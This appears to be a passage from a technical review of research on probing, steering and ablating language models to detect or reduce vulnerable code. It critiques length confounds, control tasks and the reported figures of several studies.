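| Group | Pairs | Probe | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths differ by under 5% | 564 | 72% to 83%, median 78% | 64% |
| Lengths differ by 5% to 20% | 319 | 80% to 89% | 85% |
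| Lengths differ by more | 117 | About 85% | About 85% |
| Fixed side is shorter, by any amount | 125 | 41% to 64%, median 55% | 45% |

On the 564 pairs with similar lengths, the typical probe beat word frequencies by 14 points. The hidden states therefore contain useful information that word counts miss, perhaps the order or context of the words.

This comparison doesn't rule out length as the explanation, however. The fixed side is longer in 875 of the 1,000 pairs, and only 436 pairs are outside the similar-length group. So the fixed side is longer in at least 439 of the group's 564 pairs, or 78%. Choosing the shorter side as the vulnerable one would score at least 78% on these pairs, as much as the median probe. The paper's abstract gives 50% for length on them, which is correct only if differences under 5% count as ties. But a probe can rank a pair correctly even when its two scores barely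 differ, so a small difference in length could be enough.

The 125 pairs with a shorter fixed side are better evidence. A probe that measured only length would rank all of them wrongly, but the median probe ranked 55% correctly, so the probes can't be measuring length alone. In a group of 125 pairs, 55% is indistinguishable from guessing. But the overall results imply an accuracy of roughly 85% on the other 875 pairs, and a gap of 30 points is far too large to be chance. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the probe depends on code that a patch adds.

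That conclusion applies to the probe and not necessarily to the model. The fix lengthened the function in seven out of eight pairs, so training rewarded any rule based on added code. The model's hidden states might still contain a signal about the flaw itself to which the probe gave little weight. Fixes that shorten a function may also be unusual in other ways, for example by being tangled with unrelated changes more often.

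Cichoń and Dmitruk name two controls that they did not run. The first is to train a probe only on pairs of similar length, so that it would gain less from learning about length. The second is to train a probe on the hidden states of an untrained network, which has the language model's architecture but random weights. Those hidden states still depend on which tokens the text contains and how many there are. If a probe did as well on them as on the trained model's hidden states, its success would come from the text and not from anything the model had learned.

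The second control would be especially informative because the probe's accuracy hardly depends on the model. The probe ranked 80.5% of pairs correctly with Qwen3-1.7B and 81.6% with Qwen3-14B, while the net score of the models' written verdicts rose from 3.3 points to 14.1. If the probe relied on the same understanding of code that produces the verdicts, its accuracy should have improved too.

Cichoń and Dmitruk also tried to detect the added checks directly, by asking their activation oracle, the add-on that answers questions about hidden states, whether the code ended with a bounds check or a NULL check. The probability of "yes" was only 0.4 to 5.1 percentage points higher for the fixed code than for the vulnerable code. The oracle therefore barely detected the additions that the probe seems to depend on, perhaps because the oracle is a poor tool for this task.

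### One direction in eight models

Melo and colleagues found an even stronger ranking signal in their October 2026 study, whose eight models have 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. Their 1,618 C pairs come from DeltaSecommits, the dataset behind *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?*

DeltaSecommits starts from 11,205 entries in Secommits, a collection of security fixes from 1999 to 2022. Melo, Reis and colleagues kept only fixes that changed a single file, which left 9,029, and then only vulnerabilities that took a single commit to repair, which left 4,315. They also required each entry to have an identifier, a CWE, a severity rating and a file containing code. Finally, they dropped CWEs with fewer than 30 examples and pairs missing either the vulnerable or the fixed version. This left 2,516 pairs covering 25 CWEs.

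These filters exclude many tangled commits, but none checks whether the commit repaired a flaw. They also favour small, local repairs. The researchers built both sides of each pair from GitHub's patches, so each side consists of the changed lines and some surrounding ones. An added check makes up a much larger share of such a snippet than of a whole function. This could be one reason Melo and colleagues ranked more pairs correctly than Cichoń and Dmitruk did.

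In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the directions from layers 3 to 23 ranked 87% to 88% of pairs correctly. Averages for groups of models ranged from 83% to 86%. The directions were nearly identical across layers, except at the last layer. Their average cosine similarity was 0.993, where 1 means that two directions are the same.

The result held on two other collections of C code, SVEN (423 pairs) and PreciseBugs (4,101 pairs). Melo and colleagues describe SVEN's pairs as synthetic, but He and Vechev took them from real commits. All three datasets therefore consist of real fixes, which probably follow the same patterns.

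Melo and colleagues also computed the direction from one family of weaknesses and tested it on another. It ranked an average of 83.9% of pairs correctly, but only 70% to 75% for injection flaws. They conclude that the direction isn't entirely specific to one family.

A direction that responds to common patching habits could produce the same pattern. Programmers often fix memory errors and information leaks by adding a check or a clean-up step, but they often fix injection flaws by changing how the program builds a query or command. A direction that responds to added checks would therefore do worse on injection flaws. Transfer between weaknesses shows that their fixes have something in common, but it doesn't show that the direction tracks danger.

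### Ranking pairs and labelling single samples

When a probe labeled one sample at a time, the best AUROC was only 0.648, and a small neural network did no better than a linear probe. Probes for types of weakness did far better overall but often confused similar memory errors, where they scored 0.58 to 0.72.

Melo and colleagues explain the gap by proposing that models encode vulnerability as a relation, in the form "version B is more vulnerable than version A". But the results don't require this. Suppose four fixes each add ten tokens, and a rule treats shorter code as more vulnerable:

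| Pair | Vulnerable side | Fixed side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 tokens | 110 tokens |
| 2 | 200 tokens | 210 tokens |
| 3 | 300 tokens | 310 tokens |
| 4 | 400 tokens | 410 tokens |

The rule ranks all four pairs correctly. The AUROC is the fraction it ranks correctly when every vulnerable side is compared with every fixed side, including those from other pairs. The vulnerable side is shorter in 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 of the 16 comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.625. With many more functions between 100 and 400 tokens long, the AUROC would fall close to 0.5.

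Length is a property of each function on its own, yet it ranks the two versions within a pair very well while giving a poor AUROC. The model also processes each version separately, so its hidden states can't contain a comparison between the two, and the researchers introduce that comparison by subtraction. Their results are consistent with a weak signal about vulnerability, but equally consistent with a signal about length or added checks.

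### Testing the length control

Melo and colleagues recognised that length could be a confound and tried to remove its effect with regression. At each layer, they fitted separate regressions for the vulnerable and the fixed samples to predict the hidden state from the number of tokens. They then subtracted the predictions from the hidden states and recomputed the direction from what was left.

If the formula includes an intercept, a constant term that most regressions have, this control can't work. With an intercept, the predictions for a group have the same average as the group itself. Suppose one of the numbers in the hidden state averages 3.0 for vulnerable samples and 2.6 for fixed ones. The predictions then also average 3.0 and 2.6, so both groups average zero after the subtraction:

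$$\bar{v}_{\text{left}} = \bar{s}_{\text{left}} = 0$$

The direction is the difference between these averages. The subtraction removes that whole difference, whether it came from length or from security, and so leaves nothing from which to compute the direction.

The researchers may instead have subtracted only the part of the prediction that depends on length. The prediction for group $c$ is $a_c + b_c L$, where $L$ is the number of tokens. Subtracting $b_c L$ leaves an average difference of $a_v - a_s$, the predicted gap between vulnerable and fixed code with zero tokens. Because each group has its own slope, a small error in either slope, multiplied by hundreds of tokens, could create a gap or hide one.

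The paper doesn't say whether the regression had an intercept. It states that the direction survives the adjustment but gives no ranking accuracy for the recomputed direction, so readers can't judge how much of the 87% to 88% depends on length.

The paper does give figures for a separate control on the single-sample probe. After the researchers removed the effect of the logarithm of the character count, the best AUROC for each model was between 0.64 and 0.66, about the same as before. They can't have fitted separate regressions with intercepts to the vulnerable and fixed code, because both groups would then have averaged zero, leaving a linear probe no difference to learn and an AUROC of about 0.5. The result is good evidence that length doesn't explain the single-sample AUROC. It is much weaker evidence about the ranking, where even a tiny effect of length could decide the order within a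 pair.

Averaging over tokens makes length especially hard to remove. If the hidden states before the first edit, which both versions share, add up to $P$, and the versions have $N_v$ and $N_s$ tokens, the shared beginning contributes

$$P\left(\frac{1}{N_v} - \frac{1}{N_s}\right)$$

to the difference between the two averages. This is not zero when the lengths differ, even if the edit has nothing to do with security. A straight-line regression on the token count would remove this only partly, because the effect depends on one divided by the count.

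In many language models, a few numbers in the first token's hidden state become enormous in an early layer and shrink again near the end. These numbers would make the contribution from the shared beginning large and keep it pointing the same way through most layers. This could explain why the direction hardly changes between layers 3 and 23 and then differs at the last. Melo and colleagues computed the direction from hidden states without rescaling them, but they don't test this explanation.

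### Which side is longer?

The two papers that use DeltaSecommits disagree about whether its vulnerable or fixed code is longer. Melo and colleagues write that the vulnerable code is 20% longer on average, the opposite of what Cichoń and Dmitruk found in their pairs. *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?* reports that the fixed snippets are longer, by an average of 71 to 136 tokens depending on the model's tokenizer.

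The October study used only the C pairs, which might differ from the rest but make up about 64% of the dataset. If the fixed C snippets were no longer on average than the vulnerable ones, the fixed snippets in other languages would have to be longer by at least about 200 tokens on average to produce the overall difference of 71 tokens.

The probabilities that models assigned to the code also suggest that most fixes add text. *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?* compared snippets by total probability, which falls with each extra token, and by perplexity, which measures how predictable the tokens are on average. In about 60% of comparisons, the fixed version was more predictable per token but less probable in total, which is possible only if the fixed version is longer.

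The same seems to be true of C. Out-of-bounds writes occur mostly in C and C++, and CodeLlama-13B assigned a higher total probability to the vulnerable version in almost 90% of pairs with this flaw. On average, however, the fixed version was more predictable per token.

Neither paper explains the disagreement. A few commits that delete a lot of code could make the average vulnerable snippet longer even if most fixes add code. Or the October paper may have swapped the vulnerable and fixed sides.

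Length also affects the main finding of *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?*, that models favour insecure code in about 92% of cases. A case counts if the vulnerable version does better on any of three measures, and most cases count because of total probability. The researchers argue that length isn't responsible, because the difference in token count barely correlates with which version a model prefers. But in the 60% of comparisons where the fixed version was more predictable per token, only its extra length can have made it less probable overall.

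### Missing checks and later versions

A direction that responds to missing checks could still be useful, since a missing check is often the flaw. An earlier preprint, whose code is in rufimelo99's repository *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code LLMs*, reported overlapping results. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared their features on the two sides of each pair. They found 12,588 features associated with fixed code and 3,445 with vulnerable code. In the repository, they interpret the signal roughly as a response to missing checks, with vulnerability appearing as weaker activation of features that represent defensive code.

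*Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) reports a similar result for a small model, Gemma-2-2b, which classified 472 C and C++ code samples. The model relied mainly on attention heads that detect safe coding patterns rather than signs of a vulnerability.

These findings suggest that models represent protective code, but not that they represent whether a particular operation needs protection. If a programmer added a NULL check on an unrelated variable to libplist's `parse_string_node`, the function would contain more defensive code and still have the same flaw. The feature counts are also hard to interpret, because adding any code could activate more features in the fixed version.

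Melo and colleagues raise a broader objection to their own result. The vulnerable side of a fix pair is always the older version, so the direction may partly represent whether code comes from before or after an edit. For example, programmers may add error handling and comments as code matures, whether or not they are fixing a security flaw.

Testing this requires pairs from edits that have nothing to do with security, such as refactoring. Melo and colleagues say such data are scarce for C and mention a C++ refactoring dataset with only 16 examples. Building a larger one would require finding and validating commits explicitly marked as refactoring, which they leave to future work. Random commits, like those Reis and Abreu collected, are easy to find, but some add features or silently fix flaws, so they aren't a clean comparison.

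The 2025 autoencoder study of Java bugs suggests that ordinary edits may leave similar traces. Its classifiers could often distinguish buggy functions from fixed ones, even though the bugs weren't specifically security flaws.

### What control tasks would add

A probe might also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to measure this. They studied ELMo, an early language model, using probes that assign each word in a sentence to one of 45 grammatical categories. They then created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same in every sentence. For example, "cat" might always be a preposition. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe has to memorise them word by word.

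The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes did equally well on the real task. But the large neural network learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

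Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). The first layer may have scored well partly because it made individual words easier to identify.

Memorisation is a smaller problem for fix pairs if the test functions come from new projects. A probe can memorise the labels of common words, which appear in both the training and the test sentences, but not the labels of functions that weren't in its training data. The shuffled labels in Cichoń and Dmitruk's experiment already provide a similar check. Melo and colleagues argue that comparing code within one language and one type of weakness satisfies Hewitt and Liang's requirement by construction. Such comparisons remove some confounds, but they don't measure how well a probe learns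 arbitrary labels.

On fix pairs, a probe that measured only length would have high selectivity without detecting any flaws, because hidden states contain information about length, and length correlates with the real labels but not with random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that high selectivity indicates that the model genuinely encodes the property in question, which is too strong a claim for fix pairs.

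A control task is more useful here if it targets a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when the researchers insert them into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers used two controls:

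- All states at the same position get the same random label. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising the position.
- The real labels are shuffled among the states at each position. This preserves the link between position and success but breaks any other link.

All 50 of the main probes beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they must use something besides position.

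A similar control for fix pairs could preserve the link between length and the label while breaking the label's other links. A probe's advantage over that control would show how much it gains from information other than length. Neither Cichoń and Dmitruk nor Melo and colleagues report such a control.

Selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on real and random labels, is also an imperfect measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through a prompt. The probe scored 74.5% on random grammatical labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels, because the model's representations may help.

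Even controlling for length couldn't separate a flaw from a missing check, because in so many fix pairs the vulnerable code has both. Separating them requires fixes that move a check without adding one, as the NumPy fix did, or fixes that remove the dangerous code. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's data, the fixed code was shorter in only one pair in eight.

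## Steering and ablation with contrasting code

Even if a probe passed every control for code length and for the checks that fixes add, that would not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Removing that information might leave the model's output unchanged.

To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers either steer the model by pushing its activations in a chosen direction, or ablate part of it, for example by setting a component's output to zero. But ablation can damage abilities unrelated to security, and a strong enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes. A convincing experiment therefore also measures what else changed, especially whether the code still works.

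*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, from August 2026, shows how far apart presence and use can be. The researchers trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ranked the heads by the probes' accuracy. They then switched off each of the top 256 in turn and measured how much the model's preference for safe code changed:

$$\Delta_h = \text{average of } (\delta_h - \delta_0), \qquad \delta = \ell_{\text{safe}} - \ell_{\text{vulnerable}}$$

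Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to a piece of code, $\delta_h$ is the preference with head $h$ switched off, and $\delta_0$ is the preference of the intact model.

For each of five types of weakness, the most influential head ranked 64th or lower by probe accuracy, so anyone who picked a handful of heads that way would have missed it. A head's probe rank also had almost no correlation with its effect (between −0.07 and 0.02). But that could happen even if probes ranked influential heads highly, because some heads promote safe code and others promote vulnerable code.

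### Correcting a model with mined fixes

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, from July 2025, steers a model with vectors computed from real fixes. The researchers used the SVEN pairs both to train the paper's nine probes and to compute a correction for each CWE. Each correction is a vector that points from vulnerable code towards fixed code. They computed the corrections in four ways. One takes the difference of means, two use the weights of a linear probe, and the fourth trains a small neural network to predict the correction from the current hidden state.

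While the model writes, all nine probes check the hidden state at every token. If the probe for SQL injection predicts vulnerable code, the method adds the correction for SQL injection. If several probes do so, it adds all their corrections:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha(t)\sum_{j\ \text{flagged}} c_j$$

The factor $\alpha(t)$ shrinks as the model writes more tokens, because the corrections would otherwise build up and make the output less meaningful. If no probe predicts vulnerable code, the hidden state stays as it is.

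The researchers used CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, to assess security. The security ratio is the share of generated programs in which CodeQL found none of the main CWEs. To measure whether the model could still program, they used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests.

| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Security ratio | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Difference of means | 84.0% | 81.4% |
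| Probe weights | 84.3% | 82.0% |
| Probe weights, fewer dimensions | 82.9% | 82.0% |
| Neural network | 85.7% | 81.2% |
| Probe weights, applied at every token | 81.7% | 77.0% |
| Probe weights, without the shrinking factor | 85.8% | 69.6% |

The abstract reports gains of 8.9% in security and 2.1% on HumanEval, but these come from different versions of the method. The neural network raised security by 8.9 points and HumanEval by 1.3. The probe weights raised security by 7.5 points and HumanEval by 2.1, which is only about three problems. The last two rows show the harm that the safeguards prevent. Without the shrinking factor, security was slightly higher, but the model's HumanEval score was about 10 points lower than with no correction.

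The 7B model also gained far more than the others. The best version raised security by 1.2 points in the 3B model and 0.7 points in the 14B model. When corrections computed from one 14B model were applied to a sister model, the sister model's security ratio fell from 63.6% to 58.2%.

The researchers measured security and functionality on different tasks, so the results don't show whether the programs that passed CodeQL also worked, and a program that does nothing useful can easily pass a security check.

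### Contrasts made for the purpose

The studies from 2026 build their own contrasts instead of mining fixes. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, from March, turns its multiple-choice questions into a steering vector. The researchers append each answer, (A) or (B), and subtract the hidden state for the insecure choice from the one for the secure choice. They average the differences over 50 synthetic pairs and add the average at one layer while the model writes.

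The two prompts in each comparison differ only in the final letter, so they have the same length. But if the secure snippets tend to be longer, the vector could still partly represent "the longer option". It could also represent "the better answer", though there is some evidence against this. The researchers built a vector for functional correctness in the same way, and its cosine similarity with the security vector was only 0.02 in Llama 3.1. In DeepSeek-Coder it was 0.44, so the two vectors overlap more there.

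On a benchmark of 91 prompts, steering raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure by 0.9 to 7.5 percentage points in all six models. Unit tests checked whether the programs worked, and two static analysers checked their security. The share of working programs fell by 2.4 points in CodeLlama, hardly changed in two models and rose by about 3 to 4 points in the other three. On a second benchmark, which tests security by running the programs, the share that both worked and were secure rose by 1.1 to 3.3 points in four models.

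The same paper shows why the combined measure matters. With a comment asking for secure code in front of StarCoder2's prompts, 82% of the distinct programs that compiled were secure, but only 20% of the model's programs worked, and many consisted entirely of comments.

*Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs*, from April, gets its vectors from paired instructions, one asking for a secure implementation and the other for an insecure one. It uses a separate vector for each of six types of vulnerability and reports up to 74% less insecure code across five models. This is a relative reduction, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. Sandoval, the lead researcher, writes in *The Format-Reliability Gap* (2026) that the method preserves code quality, but gives no figure. Sandoval's open questions include whether several vectors interfere with each other when a program has more than one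 risk.

According to the paper, the models that write insecure code can correctly identify and explain the flaw when asked directly. Naming a well-known flaw in a short generated program is probably easier than telling whether a function from a large C project has been patched, which may explain the apparent conflict with the paired tests, where most models could barely tell vulnerable code from fixed code. A model that calls nearly all code vulnerable would also find most flaws, so the result means little without a matching test on safe code.

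### Pairs from the model's own output

The study that ranked Llama's attention heads used pairs meant to resemble what the model itself writes. The researchers gave the model Python programming tasks, collected ten answers to each prompt and labelled the answers with CodeQL. Their dataset, CodeSec-Pairs, has 9,342 pairs covering five CWEs. The steering vectors come from the 4,260 pairs in which both programs answer the same ordinary prompt. The other 5,082 combine a safe answer with one from a prompt that asked for insecure code, and the researchers used them only to measure the influence of heads.

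Adding a single safety direction at the most influential heads reduced the share of vulnerable programs by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 9 points at the heads with the most accurate probes. But for four of the five weaknesses, it also made the programs less likely to work, by up to 18.6 points.

The researchers' solution, DuoSteer, adds a second direction for correctness. They computed it by comparing working and non-working safe programs, and added it at the heads with the most influence on correctness. The table gives the results on 274 new questions. They used CodeQL to assess security and GPT-4.1 to assess correctness.

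| Weakness | Vulnerable, before and after | Correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% → 30.0% | 72.9% → 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% → 3.9% | 90.2% → 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0% → 37.2% | 25.5% → 27.5% |
| Certificate validation | 5.9% → 7.8% | 41.2% → 60.8% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7% → 0.0% | 58.8% → 94.1% |

Averaged over these figures, the share of vulnerable programs falls by 26.1 percentage points (26.9 in the abstract) and the share of correct ones rises by 7.5. Nearly 90% of the improvement in security comes from cross-site scripting and unsafe deserialization. The researchers chose the best settings for each weakness on the test questions themselves, which makes the results look better than they would in practice. When they chose the settings on separate data, DuoSteer still beat the unsteered model on a combined score for four of the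 five weaknesses. On a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of vulnerable programs fell by about 13 points on average.

A simple prompt listing common pitfalls to avoid did almost as well on security. It reduced the share of vulnerable programs by an average of 25 percentage points, but it also reduced the share of correct programs by about 18. DuoSteer's main advantage over prompting is therefore that it keeps the code working.

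*Repairing LLM Executions for Secure Automatic Programming* intervenes on patterns that models have learned from vulnerable code, and its results also vary by weakness. For weak random number generators, the reduction was only 11%, although the researchers could still use the patterns to warn the user.

### Changing one decision at a time

Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues built the most tightly controlled pairs for *Many Repairs, One Direction* (October 2026). They had GPT models write 12,000 programs that use cryptography, 300 for each combination of four languages and ten kinds of misuse. Each program has a secure and an insecure version that differ in one decision, such as using SHA-256 instead of the broken hash function SHA-1, or 100,000 rounds of key derivation instead of 100. Rewriting every pair in four code structures gave 48,000 pairs.

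Many of these edits only swap a name or a number, so they add no check and hardly change the length. A direction computed from these swaps can't reflect the added checks and changes in length that make mined fixes hard to interpret.

The size of an edit's effect on the hidden states varied enormously. The average difference between the two versions was 14 to 22 times as large for some combinations of language and misuse as for others, so a plain average would mostly reflect the largest. Lu and colleagues therefore scaled every difference $d_i$ to length one before looking for a direction $v$ that many of them share:

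$$u_i = \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert}, \qquad v = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(u_i \cdot v)^2$$

This finds the line that best fits all the differences. They then checked that line and nine other candidates, and kept the one that pointed from insecure to secure code for the most kinds of misuse.

Adding the direction raised the share of secure programs by 5.3 to 15.0 percentage points in five models. The share of structurally valid programs, which compile or parse and contain the required operations, fell by 1.7 to 3.2 points in four models and rose by 1.4 in the fifth. Doubling the strength reduced validity further. Lu and colleagues did not test whether the programs produced the right results, so the harm to correctness could be larger than the drop in validity.

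Their strongest evidence for a shared signal comes from tests that left the targeted kind of misuse out of the data. A direction computed from the other nine kinds still raised security by 3.9 to 13.2 points. When the target was the number of key-derivation rounds, no pair in the data changed that number, so the direction can't simply represent setting it to 100,000. All ten kinds involve cryptography, so the result doesn't extend to memory errors or missing permission checks.

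### Control and realism

| Study | Contrast | Effect on security | Effect on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Mixture of Linear Corrections* | Real fixes | Up to 8.9 points more secure programs | 1.3 points better in that version, on other tasks |
| *Security-by-Design* | Answer choices | 0.9 to 7.5 points more programs that are secure and work | From 2.4 points worse to 4.1 better |
| *Surgical Repair* | Paired instructions | Up to 74% less insecure code | Holds, according to Sandoval |
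| *Interpreting and Steering* | The model's own programs | 26 points fewer vulnerable programs | 7.5 points better on average, up to 11.5 worse |
| Lu and colleagues | Edits to one decision | 5.3 to 15.0 points more secure programs | Validity from 3.2 points worse to 1.4 better |

The numbers in the table aren't comparable, because the models, tasks and measures differ. Lu and colleagues compared three kinds of contrast under the same conditions. They put their program pairs into the answer-choice format, wrote paired instructions for the same kinds of misuse, and steered each model at the same layer and strength. Averaged over the five models, security rose by 9.7 points with directions from the programs themselves, 5.4 with answer choices and 3.1 with instructions. The comparison favours their method, since they had chosen the layer using the program pairs. It also replaces *Surgical Repair*'s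 separate vectors with a single one, which may partly explain that method's low score. The comparison doesn't include mined fixes.

Constructed contrasts let the designer control what differs between the two sides and avoid the problem of tangled commits. CodeSec-Pairs gives less control, because two answers to the same prompt can differ in many ways. But its hidden states come from code that the model wrote itself, which is closer to how steering is used in practice.

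The drawback is that the flaws are simpler and more familiar. A reader can spot the use of SHA-1 on one line, whereas the missing check in libplist's `parse_string_node` matters only because of what `malloc` can return. The steering studies mostly cover simple flaws like the use of SHA-1. None of the five weaknesses in CodeSec-Pairs is a memory error, although memory errors make up much of the mined C data.

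Constructed data can also make the evaluation circular. CodeQL both labelled CodeSec-Pairs and evaluated the steered programs. If the vector steered the model away from the patterns that CodeQL recognises, the scores would improve even if other flaws remained. The mined SVEN pairs have less of this problem because people decided which functions were vulnerable.

Melo and colleagues' direction, which has the best ranking accuracy on mined pairs, has not yet been tested as a steering vector. They suggest that it could serve as a reward signal for training safer models, but leave open whether one direction is enough for all types of vulnerability. If the direction mainly represents added code, steering with it might produce longer programs with more checks, useful or not.

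Steering can also make code less safe, and several of the papers warn of this risk.

### Removing parts of Gemma

The steering studies differ on where in a model to intervene. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections* got its best results at the last attention block, and *Surgical Repair* located the failure in the final layer. But *Security-by-Design* found the largest effects at layers 12 to 15 and almost none at late layers. The influential heads in Llama were scattered across the network.

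*Dissecting the Black Box*, from May 2026, tries to locate the computation by removing parts of a model while it judges code. It tests Gemma-2-2b, a 26-layer model, on 472 functions from PrimeVul. It removes a layer by replacing the layer's activations with their average over the dataset. Removing layer 11 cut the detection of vulnerable functions from 100% to 6%.

The researchers ran this test only on functions that the model had classified correctly, so the 100% doesn't measure the model's skill. The reported percentages fit a sample of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those were all the functions that the intact model classified correctly, out of 236 of each kind, it detected only 35% of the vulnerable ones.

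| Part removed | Vulnerable functions still correct | Safe functions still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| One attention head in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The researchers interpret layer 11 as the place where the model labels code as vulnerable, and "safe" as its default answer. The results for layers 6 and 10 fit this idea fairly well, since the model labeled almost everything safe without them. The result for layer 11 doesn't fit, because without that layer the model also misclassified 35% of the safe functions. It got safe code wrong far more often than it got vulnerable code right. This looks more like general disruption than the loss of a vulnerability detector.

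The 20 neurons are more interesting, because they make up less than 0.2% of their layer and removing them left the answers on safe code mostly intact. The researchers chose them because they were more active on vulnerable functions. But the paper doesn't compare them with 20 randomly chosen neurons, and neurons that respond to some other difference between the two groups of functions could have the same effect.

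The sample has equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, but the paper doesn't describe them as matched pairs or mention any control for length. It reports between 25,000 and 220,000 active values per layer for vulnerable functions and 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. Each of Gemma's hidden states has only 2,304 numbers, so these counts probably add up the values for many tokens. If so, the counts for vulnerable functions may be higher simply because those functions were much longer.

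Length could also explain the paper's main finding, that the model relies on heads that detect safe code. The researchers scored each head by comparing its attention on vulnerable ($v$) and safe ($s$) functions:

$$I = (m_v - m_s) + 0.5\,(H_s - H_v)$$

Here $m$ is the average of the head's strongest attention weight and $H$ measures how widely its attention spreads. A negative score means that attention is more concentrated on safe functions, and all five top heads had negative scores. However, attention can spread over more tokens in a longer function, so if the vulnerable functions were longer, many heads would get negative scores without detecting anything about safety.

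Ablating a single head also had the opposite of the predicted effect. If a head recognises safe code, and the model calls code vulnerable when such heads stay inactive, then switching the head off should lead to more "vulnerable" verdicts. When the researchers switched off one of the five heads, in layer 0, the model instead stopped detecting 38% of the vulnerable functions, while only 5% of its answers on safe functions changed.

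The experiments do support the more modest conclusion that Gemma's "vulnerable" verdicts depend on computations in all four layers that the researchers ablated, and partly on a small group of neurons in layer 7. It remains unclear whether those computations concern security. Other layers may matter just as much. In a separate test, adding the average activations of safe functions to those of vulnerable ones changed the most verdicts at layer 14, which the researchers hadn't ablated.

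### How wrong pairs weaken a steering vector

Some pairs in the mined datasets are mislabelled. The main results of the steering studies don't include a measurement of how much this reduces a steering vector's effect, but a simple calculation gives a rough estimate.

Random label errors mostly cancel in the average, and scaling the vector to a fixed length then restores nearly all of its effect. Errors that share a habit, such as adding code, don't cancel. Suppose a share $p$ of the pairs has correct labels. When the average difference for the mislabelled pairs is as long as the one for the correct pairs and at right angles to it, the part of the push that goes in the intended direction is

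$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}}$$

This is 99% when 90% of the labels are right, 83% when 60% are, and 32% when 25% are. Roughly 90% of the labels are right in the cleaner collections, and the lowest estimate for Big-Vul is roughly 25%. At 25%, most of the push would go towards whatever the mislabelled patches have in common, which might also damage the code.

Collecting more pairs wouldn't solve this. *Security-by-Design* reports that its vector hardly changed after 50 pairs, but a stable vector can still contain a pattern that most pairs share.

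Lu and colleagues found that a plain average of the pairs' differences, which lets pairs with large differences dominate, raised security by 0.9 to 3.9 points less than an average that weighted every pair equally. Their labels were correct by design, so the loss came only from the unequal weights. Large tangled commits could dominate an average of mined pairs in the same way. He and Vechev's add-on controlled a model better after training on a small, clean set than on a much larger unchecked one. This suggests that wrong pairs do harm, although the add-on isn't a difference-of-means vector.

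CodeSec-Pairs used GPT-4.1 to help classify what distinguished the safe program from the vulnerable one in each pair, such as an added check or a safer function. The difference was unclear in 55% of pairs for path traversal and 60% for certificate validation. Steering with a single direction at the influential heads reduced the share of vulnerable programs by only 5.8 percentage points for path traversal and raised it by 1.9 points for certificate validation. It reduced the share by 37.3 points for cross-site scripting, where most safe programs had an added check, and by 45.1 points for unsafe deserialization, where most used a safer function. With only five weaknesses, the link between unclear differences and weaker steering could be a coincidence. Certificate validation also had little room for improvement, because only 3 of its 51 programs were vulnerable before steering.
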